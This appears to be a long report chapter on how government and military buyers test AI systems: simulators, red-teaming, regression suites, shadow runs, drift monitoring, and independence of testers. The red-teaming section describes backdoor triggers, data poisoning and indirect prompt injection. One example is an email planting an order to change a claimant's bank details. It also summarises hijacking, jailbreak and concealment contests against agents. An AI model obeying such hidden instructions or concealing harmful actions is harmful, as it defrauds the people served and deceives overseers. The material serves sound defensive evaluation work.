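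AI software first flew the X-62A in December 2022, initially against simulated opponents. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023 the aircraft flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. By then the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board did not need to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

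Heron's four billion simulations were mainly for training, so they provide little evidence of how often its AI would fail in a test. Twenty-one flights are too few to establish high reliability. Even if one unchanged version had completed all 21 without a failure, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 13% of flights. Because the software kept changing, the flights are stronger evidence that an AI pilot can move from a simulator to a real aircraft than of how reliable it is.

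### Checking the simulator

The simulator needs verification and validation too. Validating it means checking that its results are close enough to reality for a particular use. An official then accredits it, which means accepting it for that use.

For the drone detector, testers could fly 40 live missions and log the light, the wind and every truck's position. They would then recreate each mission in the simulator and compare the results. They should compare recall in each condition as well as on average, because a simulator that is too easy in rain and too hard in clear weather could still match the live average. They should also decide in advance how large a difference they will accept.

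Testers can't validate the simulator with the same missions that engineers used to adjust it, so they need to set some missions aside. Validation also applies only to the conditions that the missions covered, so forty flights in daylight would not show whether the simulator is realistic at night.

Building and validating a simulator can take years. The F-35 fighter completed its initial operational testing only in September 2023, after 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, a military simulator that arrived years late.

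### Combining simulated and live results

Seif and colleagues recommend treating simulations, laboratory tests and live tests as one body of evidence, and recording how realistic each source was. They call this multi-fidelity testing, where fidelity means how accurately a test represents the system and its surroundings. They also compared how well vision models worked on video-game scenes and on real combat footage. They found that the methods for combining such evidence, many of them from fields such as materials design, still needed adapting for AI.

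Testers can use live missions to correct the simulator's average through prediction-powered inference, the method that corrects a model grader's score with caseworkers' marks. Suppose the drone succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated missions. Testers then fly 40 live missions in a similar mix of conditions and recreate each one in the simulator. The drone succeeds in 34 live missions (85%) and 36 recreated ones (90%). The simulator overstated the success rate by five percentage points in these missions, so the corrected estimate is 85%.

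The live missions alone also give 85%, but the correction can make that estimate more precise. If the simulated and live results differ on only two of the 40 missions, the margin of error is roughly 7 points. With the live missions alone it would be about 11 points, and the programme would need more than 100 live flights to reduce it to 7.

The simulator must fail on the same missions as the real drone for this to work. Suppose it predicts success on all six missions that failed in reality, and failure on four that succeeded. Its average is still 90%, but the margin of error for the corrected estimate is now about 15 points, which is larger than it would be without the simulator. More simulated missions would not help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 comparisons.

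A Bayesian method starts with an estimate from the simulator and updates it with live results. Testers first have to decide how much weight to give the simulated missions. If they count all 10,000 as real flights, the combined estimate is 90%, and the 40 live missions hardly affect it. If they treat the simulations as equal to 20 live flights, the estimate is about 87%. A vendor would probably prefer the first calculation, so the buyer should settle the weight before the live tests begin.

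### Shortages of ranges, targets and simulators

Live tests depend on facilities that are already in short supply. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from its fiscal 2025 report, says that modern weapons need far more airspace than the open-air ranges have. It calls for larger, connected ranges and long flight corridors over land. It also calls for safe areas where several unmanned systems can operate together, with dedicated radio frequencies, recording instruments and up-to-date stand-ins for enemy equipment.

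Many targets and simulated threats are also missing or outdated. The Navy needs a mobile target that can represent a diesel-electric submarine, and the Army has no fighter aircraft of its own to test air defence sensors against. The ranges need more radar and jamming equipment to recreate a crowded battlefield. The replacements for two ageing ships that track missile tests will not be fully ready until fiscal 2030 and 2031.

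Simulation can't yet fill all these gaps. DOT&E warns that adversaries are developing weapons faster than the DoD can develop validated, detailed models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community. The Joint Simulation Environment needs more aircraft, weapons and radio emitters, and should represent cyberattacks. For autonomous systems, DOT&E wants a credible synthetic range that supports software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests.

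The list describes needs but does not show which AI programmes have had to cut or delay tests. According to the list, testing AI requires more staff who can integrate software and analyse data, and DOT&E plans to study what expertise the test workforce lacks after its recent cuts. A drone programme that needs a jamming range should probably reserve the range, and the people who can process the recordings, while it is still writing the requirement.

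## How is resistance to deliberate attack tested?

Suppose the vehicle detector misses one truck in 1,000 because of unusual shadows. That may be acceptable if such shadows are rare, but an enemy who works out which patterns of light and dark cause the misses can paint them on every truck. The average miss rate under ordinary conditions is therefore a poor measure of the risk from attack, and testers have to search for the inputs an attacker would choose, a practice called red-teaming.

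### The main kinds of attack

- **Altered inputs:** The attacker changes what the system sees, for example by painting a vehicle or adding faint noise to an image. In a well-known experiment, altered stop signs led a classifier to report speed limit signs.
- **Poisoned training data:** The attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. In a backdoor attack, the model then behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a certain mark on a roof.
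- **Hidden instructions:** The attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or document, and an agent that reads it follows them instead of the user's. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking.
- **Extraction of private data:** The attacker questions a model repeatedly to recover information from its training data.

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study, describes altered inputs, poisoning and extraction. It treats ordinary break-ins as the first risk, because an intruder in the network can reach the data, the model and its outputs. It also found that most published attacks assumed unimpeded access to the model, which normal military security should prevent. But it notes that camouflage requires no access, and that an attack developed on one model may work on another.

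Hidden instructions are a larger exception, because anyone who can email a benefits office can send text to an agent that reads the office's mail.

Altered inputs are fairly easy to test, since a harness can change the images and run the detector again. Backdoors are much harder to test for. The National Academies committee considered it infeasible to try every possible trigger, so it suggested that testers simulate a backdoor attack and check whether the system's monitor detects the failure. To test whether an attacker could extract training data, testers can add invented personal records to that data and check whether the system reveals them when questioned.

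### How a harness automates red-teaming

To test the agent that reads benefit appeals in a sandbox, the harness puts a malicious instruction in an invented claimant's email, such as an order to change another claimant's bank details, and then gives the agent its ordinary work. An automated test of this kind needs a library of attacks, a rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded, repeated attempts, and a report of how the success rate varies with the attacker's effort.

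CAISI's private benchmark, HijackEval, tests agents that use tools in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tries 31 public attacks with four malicious tasks and three hiding places. It picks the best attack for each combination of task and hiding place on a development set, then measures that attack on separate test scenarios. A real attacker would also practise first and then use whatever worked best.

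A second program searches for new attacks tailored to each model. CAISI plots the success rate of the best attack found so far against the number of candidates tried. It runs each search five times because luck affects how soon a good attack turns up. The curve shows a buyer whether finding an effective attack takes five candidates or 500.

The rule for counting an attack as successful can change the result considerably. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents without leaving a clue in the agents' final replies. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored how well the reply concealed it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An agency that cares about any change to a bank account should also count attacks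 that the user would notice.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants made 271,588 attempts in the competition and asked for 67,634 of them to be judged, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of judged attempts.

The harness should measure how well the agent does its normal work at the same time, because an agent that refused to open any email would resist every attack in the library but fail at its job. The National Academies committee found that greater resistance to attack often lowers ordinary performance.

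### Persistent attackers

A success rate for one attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | Almost 100% |

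The top row uses the lowest rate from the competition, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the bottom row uses the highest, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 50 attempts, an attack with a 0.5% success rate will probably fail every time, while one with a 2% rate will probably succeed at least once, even though a buyer might reasonably see little difference between the two rates.

These figures are only a guide, because real attempts aren't independent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a test of five malicious goals in which attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average chance of at least one success rose to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance, at least one success would have been practically certain. But the average combined goals that the agent usually carried out with others that it rarely did, and repeating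 an attack that almost never works helps little.

CAISI recommends reporting each of the five attack goals separately, because an average gives them equal weight. One was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and another was stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

The repeated test also used the same attack each time, whereas a person would change the wording after a failure. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas when it ended.

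Buyers can use the formula to set a requirement. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 attacks a year and will accept a 5% chance that any succeeds. The success rate per attack then has to be no more than about 0.005%, and showing that would take some 58,000 independent test attempts without a success. Few agencies could afford this, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried. It is usually cheaper to block senders after a few suspicious emails, or to limit the damage, for example by requiring a caseworker to approve every change of bank details.

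### CAISI's tests of agents and Chinese models

In January 2025, CAISI published hijacking experiments showing that tailoring an attack to a model can make it much more likely to succeed. It tested agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the tasks and measuring them on others. The best succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three simulated settings that the team hadn't used to develop them.

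The model is now old, so neither figure describes current products. The experiment also doesn't show how often real attackers would succeed, since a real office may have filters or staff who notice a strange email.

The later competition tested 13 newer models with 464 participants, and every model failed at least once. Its conditions also favoured the attacker, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to provoke, although each attack had to succeed in a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, but an attacker might do better over several exchanges.

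CAISI has also compared Chinese and American models. In September 2025 it found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on the leading American models it tested. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also covers jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's safety rules. When testers used one common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

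The factor of 12 isn't useful without the underlying rates. It could mean 6% against 0.5%, or 60% against 5%, and a buyer might accept the first but not the second. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore don't cover any extra protection in DeepSeek's own service.

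Results had changed by July 2026, when none of the 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also resisted the automated search for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their vendors' additional safeguards and GLM-5.2 without any, because that is how a buyer would normally receive each product. The test therefore can't separate the strength of a model from the strength of its safeguards. The automated search also covered only one malicious task and one hiding place.

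### CDAO's medical chatbots

Human testers can find problems that an attack library doesn't cover. In January 2025, CDAO announced the results of a pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three language models. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the pilot, which covered clinical note summaries and a medical advice chatbot (DefenseScoop, 2025). Participants found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*).

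The total of 800 problems was published without the number of attempts, so it can't be read as a success rate. Finding that many would be alarming in 2,000 conversations but perhaps not in 200,000. The total also combines biases with security weaknesses and doesn't show how many could have harmed a patient. Clinicians are well placed to recognise dangerous advice, but they may be less inventive than a determined attacker.

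The pilot's examples may be its most lasting product. CDAO planned to build test datasets from the findings, which a harness could later use to test other medical chatbots for the same problems.

### DARPA's field tests

Very little public evidence exists on attacks against military AI in the field. DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to fielded systems remain largely unknown. The SABER programme aims to build a red team that can measure these risks. The programme combines attacks that use physical objects, altered data, hacking and radio jamming, first against a self-driving ground vehicle and then against a drone.

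*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out four experiments for each machine over nine months. The red team can attack many points, including the surroundings, the sensors, the links that carry sensor data, and the model's training pipeline. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

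SABER scores the red team's effectiveness, R, as:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. For the ground vehicle, performance means average speed, so if an attack cuts it from 8 metres per second to 4, P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 2. The programme's target is for R to be 20% above its starting value by the third experiment and 40% above it by the fourth.

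This is a sensible way to include the attacker's effort, but a buyer has to read R carefully because it can rise even when the attack does no more damage. For example, if the red team halves its costs while the vehicle still slows to 4 metres per second, R rises to 2.4 and meets the 20% target. A programme office would need P, T and C separately to decide what to fix.

SABER's scope is also narrow. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it excludes language models and doesn't develop defences, though the red team will share what it learns with the machines' operators. DARPA must approve any publication, so other buyers may see few of the findings. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May 2026, and no test results were public by early December.

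### Whether attack libraries go out of date

Critics argue that fixed attack libraries mostly measure whether a vendor has seen the attacks before. *AgentDojo* (2024) warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops a given attack but isn't robust, so it was designed to let testers keep adding new attacks. The National Academies committee had made a similar point in 2023 about defences trained on known attacks.

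A low attack success rate on a fixed library of attacks can give false reassurance. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences that did well against fixed attacks. When attackers could observe the results and revise their attempts, they succeeded up to 50% of the time. The test used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate for a typical task is probably lower.

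The usual defence of attack libraries is that old attacks still catch regressions. A vendor may fix a weakness in one version and reintroduce it in the next, or never fix it at all. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. Testing with a library that included this jailbreak would have caught the weakness within minutes. A library also lets evaluators run the same attacks on every bidder's system, which a search tailored to each system can't do.

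Both arguments are right, so the two kinds of test have different uses. An agency can require every version to pass the fixed library as a minimum, without treating a pass as proof of security. It can then give red-teamers the same time and budget to attack each bidder's product, and add the successful attacks to the library. The agency has to keep these new attacks private, as with other held-back test data, and also because criminals could use them. Gray Swan similarly published only 95 attacks, none of which had worked on a closed model, and gave the full set to the British and American institutes.

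When a search for attacks finds nothing, the search itself also needs checking. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an automated attacker, but the attacker got no signal that would help it improve its attempts, so the paper does not report the failed runs as evidence of robustness. An agency in the same position could run its attack program against a product with a known weakness. If the program finds nothing there either, the test is probably at fault.

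## What has to be tested again after deployment?

An acceptance test covers one version of a system, with one group of users, at one time. Within months the vendor may release a new model, the agency may edit the system's instructions, and an enemy may repaint its trucks. CDAO therefore warns that testing "cannot stop at deployment". No agency can repeat every acceptance test every week, so it has to decide which tests to run after which changes.

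| What changes | What might show it | Test that should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor's notice, a new file hash, or different answers to fixed daily questions | All the earlier tests, then a trial beside the old version |
| Prompt, tools or documents | The agency's own change log, or more failed tool calls | All the earlier tests, including tasks the edit shouldn't affect |
| Incoming data | A different mix of topics or weather, or falling confidence | A newly labelled sample from recent use |
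| Users | New staff, or a change in how often users correct the output | An exercise with known errors in it |
| Adversary | Reports of a new attack, or a cluster of unexplained misses | A new red-team test |

Changes in users' behaviour are easy to overlook. Suppose caseworkers accepted 80% of the drafting assistant's letters without edits in its first month and accept 97% a year later. The letters may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading them. Giving caseworkers drafts with planted errors would distinguish the two explanations.

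### Regression suites

For the benefits chatbot, a regression suite (the tests that the team repeats after every change) could start with the 400 acceptance questions, and the team could add a test whenever a caseworker reports a serious error. The suite should also include attacks that worked in red-teaming and checks for things the chatbot must never do, such as revealing another claimant's address.

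A chatbot's answers vary between runs, so the team should rerun the old version in the same week as the new one, with several attempts at each question. If the old version gets a question right nine times in ten and the new one only three, the team should investigate, but a drop from nine to eight doesn't need investigation. Rerunning the old version also checks the harness, because if the old version's score has fallen too, the cause is probably the grader or the documents.

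A test suite that grows by adding past errors gradually becomes harder than the real work. It is good at catching old faults that return, but its average score no longer estimates how often the chatbot is right in service. The agency should report results on the added cases separately from results on a representative sample of recent questions.

### When a better version is worse at one task

Suppose the vendor releases a new version of the chatbot, and the agency runs both versions on the 400 questions:

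| Topic | Questions | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 160 | 136 (85%) | 148 (93%) |
| Payments | 120 | 102 (85%) | 111 (93%) |
| Documents | 80 | 66 (83%) | 74 (93%) |
| Appeals | 40 | 36 (90%) | 26 (65%) |
| All | 400 | 340 (85%) | 359 (90%) |

The new version scores almost five points higher overall but 25 points lower on appeals. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If 12 appeals questions went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.3% of the time. But the agency looked at four topics, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a split by chance, so it should write another 100 appeals questions before it blames the vendor.

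Whether to accept the new version depends on the harm each error causes. If the public asks 100,000 questions a year in the same proportions, the new version would make 7,250 fewer errors on the other topics and 2,500 more on appeals. It is therefore the worse choice if a wrong answer about an appeal does, on average, more than 2.9 times as much harm as one on the other topics. That seems likely, since a claimant who misses the deadline may lose the grant.

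The agency could use the new version for everything except appeals, and either keep the old version for those questions while the vendor still offers it or send them to caseworkers. It could also try to fix the new version by adding instructions about dates, but it would then have to run the whole suite again, because the instructions might affect answers on other topics.

### Shadow runs and staged release

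In a shadow run, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but nobody sees or acts on the new version's outputs. The harness logs both answers for comparison. This tests the new version on real questions at no risk to claimants.

Caseworkers can concentrate on the questions where the two versions disagree. Suppose both versions of the chatbot answer the same 20,000 questions in a week and disagree on 8% of them, or 1,600. Caseworkers mark a random 200 of these. Only the new version is right in 110, only the old one in 60, and neither in 30. The new version is right in 50 more cases, or 25% of the sample. Because the versions disagree on only 8% of questions, this makes the new one about 2 points more accurate overall, with a margin of error of about 1 point. This comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, so caseworkers should also mark some of the answers on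 which the versions agree.

Shadow runs work less well for conversations. The claimant replies to the old chatbot's answer, so the agency can fairly judge only the new chatbot's first response. Agents are even harder to test this way, because their later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. An agent in a shadow run can read the live case, but the harness has to send its changes to a sandbox copy.

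The next step is a staged release, in which the agency gives the new version to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Choosing the first users at random makes the comparison with the old version fair. A release to 5% of users would cover about 1,000 questions a week, which is enough to notice a common fault. If a serious error occurs once in 10,000 answers, however, the first week has only about a 10% chance of containing one, so a staged release is better at limiting the damage from rare faults than at finding them.

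Military units can't usually be chosen at random, and one may work in easier terrain than another. A commander could introduce a new vehicle detector first on routes where convoys have another source of warning. However the new version is introduced, somebody has to be able to restore the old one quickly. This is simple with stored weights, but depends on the vendor when the model runs on the vendor's computers.

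### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual change in the data a system meets, or in the relation between those data and the right answers. Testers can monitor the first kind without knowing any right answers. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of each category in recent data (p) with its share in the acceptance test (q):

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Suppose the drone programme accepts its detector in the dry region from the earlier example, where the weather is 80% clear, 15% rain and 5% fog. If it then uses the detector on the coast, where the weather is 50% clear, 20% rain and 30% fog, the index is about 0.60. As a rough rule of thumb, analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

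An alarm is a reason to label some recent frames and measure recall, but it doesn't prove there is a problem, because the index would be just as high if the detector worked perfectly in fog. Missing a real problem is more dangerous than a false alarm. If the agency changes the appeal period, claimants may keep asking the same questions, and the index would then stay near zero while the chatbot gave everyone the old deadline. The agency would catch this only by checking the chatbot's answers against currently correct ones.

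Too many alarms are also a problem. If a team checks ten independent measures a week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of weeks will produce at least one. Requiring the same measure to exceed its limit two weeks in a row cuts this to about 2.5%, but delays real alarms by a week.

### Late outcomes and closed networks

If a fraud investigation takes six months and the vendor replaces the screening model every three months, the agency will have retired each version before it learns how often that version was wrong. Early results can also be misleading, because simple cases close sooner than complicated ones.

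One remedy is to save each claim exactly as it looked on the day of the decision. Once the outcome is known, the agency can run the current version on the saved claim and compare its answer with that outcome. This tests the version in use, but on six-month-old fraud, and fraudsters may have changed their methods since. For a targeting aid, the true outcome may never be known if nobody can visit the site to identify the vehicle.

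On an air-gapped or classified network, the outcomes may be known, but the people who could fix the fault can't see them. The vendor might learn that recall fell from 90% to 80% without receiving any of the frames the system missed. Even the totals can be sensitive, since the number of detections in a week may reveal where a unit was operating.

The agency can run the harness inside the network and send out only figures that a security officer has reviewed. Testers can try to recreate the fault with unclassified images, but must then confirm that the repair works on the classified ones. The agency can also bring in the vendor's staff. The published terms of OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, for example, provide for engineers with security clearances to help the government. Vendor engineers can diagnose a fault faster than anyone else, but the agency shouldn't let them decide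 whether their own repair has passed.

### The 30-day target

All this takes time, and the DoD wants new models quickly. In a January 2026 strategy (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered CDAO to get the latest models into use within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models and wrote that the department could not work with models months or years old.

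The strategy also calls for removing "blockers" to a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. This could mean clearing obstacles to testing or treating testing as an obstacle. The second reading is more likely, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A new board can waive requirements that don't come from law. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, compares the 30-day rule with the binding provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which the board can't waive.

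The case for speed is reasonable, because an old model may be much less capable than its successor, and the strategy also calls for transparent metrics and feedback from operators within days. Thirty days can be enough if the harness is ready, with a day or two for the regression suite, two weeks for a shadow run and the rest for a staged release. It is too short for a team that still has to write its questions, and it is also short for rare tasks. A task that comes up 20 times a week produces only 40 cases in a two-week shadow run, fewer than the 59 successes in a row needed to rule out a 5% failure rate.

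A better rule would require a decision within 30 days instead of deployment. The chatbot version that lost 25 points on appeals could then be delayed without anyone missing the deadline.

An official said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The official did not describe the testing done in that time. Four days would be enough to run a prepared regression suite, but probably not a useful shadow run.

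### Replacing Claude on classified systems

The largest known replacement began with a contract dispute. Anthropic insisted on terms that barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a vendor has no place in the chain of command.

In late February 2026, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the military got six months to phase out the company's products. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems at the time.

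The most prominent system affected was Maven, which used Claude to help analyse intelligence. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the Georgetown researcher Lauren Kahn says Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an independent agent, and was not connected to weapons. A source close to Palantir, which runs Maven, said swapping the models was simple. Removing Claude from each integration, getting security approval for its replacement, and retraining people were slower.

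The replacement took about seven months:

- In mid-March, CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
- On May 1, the department signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks, as Martin reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).
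- In August, officials told reporters that close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude had switched.
- In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, put the figure at about 90%, and said that Maven had switched months earlier, according to Vincent.
- By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried a BBC report.

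The August and September figures conflict, perhaps because officials counted different things. The break also had exceptions. In August the National Security Agency was still using Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, to test defences and look for weaknesses in foreign networks. The Air Force told contractors in July to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, but within a month told them they could wait. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

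From the start of March, the Pentagon had 25 heavy users of AI in five military commands try models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). The models responded differently to the same prompts, and adapting the prompts to each model improved the results. A team that switches models therefore has to rewrite its prompts and test them on the new model.

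In May, a senior official declined to share metrics or interim rankings, but said the department might publish the final evaluation. The public accounts of the migration in August and September contain no results from that evaluation. Michael said in September that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but he gave no figures. If those users were comparing a new ChatGPT with the Claude version they had used months before, some of the difference may be due to the age of the models.

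Preferences from such a small group are also weak evidence. In a vote between two models, at least 18 of the 25 users would have to choose the same one before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even a unanimous vote would not show which model made fewer mistakes about a target.

Kahn also worries that people will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Testers could measure this by mixing real errors from the new model with correct outputs and counting how many of the errors Maven's experienced users catch. Repeating the test after a month would show whether these users had learned the new model's weaknesses.

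### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI on unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), so even a rare fault could affect many people.

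Almost all of the public record of testing before the US military received ChatGPT is about security. Work on the military version began in February, and months of security testing followed, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A former defence official said that, for models on the portal, the Defense Information Systems Agency usually builds a separate environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. ChatGPT was accredited at Impact Level 5, which allows it to handle sensitive but unclassified data.

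That accreditation is evidence that the data are reasonably safe, but not that the answers are right. The Department of War's launch announcement lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses but gives no test results for any of them. A defence official told Nextgov that they personally preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. The department may have run performance tests without publishing them.

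A unit could test the models on its own work. For example, an OpenAI official suggested using ChatGPT to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. A logistics office could build a test of this from last year's updates, using the discrepancies its staff eventually found as the answer key. But one official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API access, so running the test would be laborious. If staff had to paste in 400 questions three times each, at two minutes a time, testing one model would take 40 hours, and they would have to do it again for the next version.

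## Who runs the tests, and how independent are they?

Two testers with the same harness and the same drone frames can still give a buyer different advice. One might leave out the foggy frames, repeat a test that went badly, or call 81% recall good enough when the other wouldn't. A buyer therefore needs to know what access and skill a tester has, and what the tester stands to gain from the result.

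| Tester | Access | Skill | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Weights, training data and logs | Knows the model best and the mission least | Wants to sell the product |
| Programme office | Whatever the contract gives it | Knows the requirement, but may have few AI specialists | Wants to deliver on time and within budget |
| Service test agency | The programme's data, plus ranges and real operators | Strong on military operations, uneven on AI | Separate from the programme, but part of the service that wants the system |
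| DOT&E | Test plans and data for the programmes it oversees | Strong on test design, but with fewer experts since 2025 | No stake in a programme, but the defense secretary can cut its staff |
| Outside contractor | Whatever the government shares | Often strong on AI testing | Wants more contracts, and may sell AI itself |
| National AI institute | Public models, and others that developers volunteer | Strong on language models, weaker on military missions | Sells nothing, but needs developers' cooperation |

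The testers with the most access generally gain the most from a good result. A programme office can see the vendor's data early and get faults fixed quickly, so it is well suited to run regression tests. But a failed acceptance test delays the office's own programme, which is a good reason for someone else to run acceptance tests.

In the US military, the services' own test agencies usually run the operational tests. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plans for major programmes, monitors the testing, and reports to Congress and the defense secretary.

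CAISI is further removed from purchasing decisions, but it still faces pressure. Defense One reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, renegotiated an agreement to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A developer that dislikes CAISI's results could stop volunteering its models. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so buyers have some reason to check the methods behind CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models.

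### The cuts at DOT&E

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian posts, 15 military staff and at most one senior executive. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also ended contractor support within seven days and put the office's senior executives on leave. According to the order, the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

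Accounts differ on how large the office was before the order. A defence official told Military Times that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* gives 118 civilians, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The order cut the civilian staff by 63% to 76%, depending on the count.

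Those jobs can't account for most of the claimed saving, because cutting 96 posts would save only $24 million a year even at $250,000 each. The office cost about $377 million a year, according to CBS News, and much of that went on contracts. The largest loss was probably the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research centre that provided analysts and managed the office's test data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) puts the number of contract staff affected at 100 to 200.

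### Reasons and objections

In his order, Hegseth justified the change by saying that some of the office's work was redundant, fell outside its legal duties and slowed the delivery of weapons. A spokesman added that the change would place more trust in the services, which have their own testers.

The first reason has some support outside the administration. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E's scope had grown over the years, that its work was valuable but burdensome, and that scaling it back might make sense. But the department hasn't published the internal study behind the order. A former senior defence official pointed out in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* that the order doesn't explain why the office needs exactly 30 people or how the department calculated the saving.

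The argument about speed is harder to judge. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E approved 28 test strategies and 87 test plans and rejected only one of each, so it rarely blocked a programme outright. Its reviews may still cause delays, since programmes often revise a plan several times before approval. Cutting reviewers could lengthen those delays, because the law still requires DOT&E to approve the plans for major programmes. The same former official warned that the cuts could slow programmes, and questioned their effect on the testing of AI and autonomous systems.

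Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during the first Trump administration, said that about 30 people couldn't do everything the law requires of the office. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, objected that the services' own testers may lack the influence to get faults fixed. DOT&E's reports go to Congress and the press, which makes them harder for a service to ignore.

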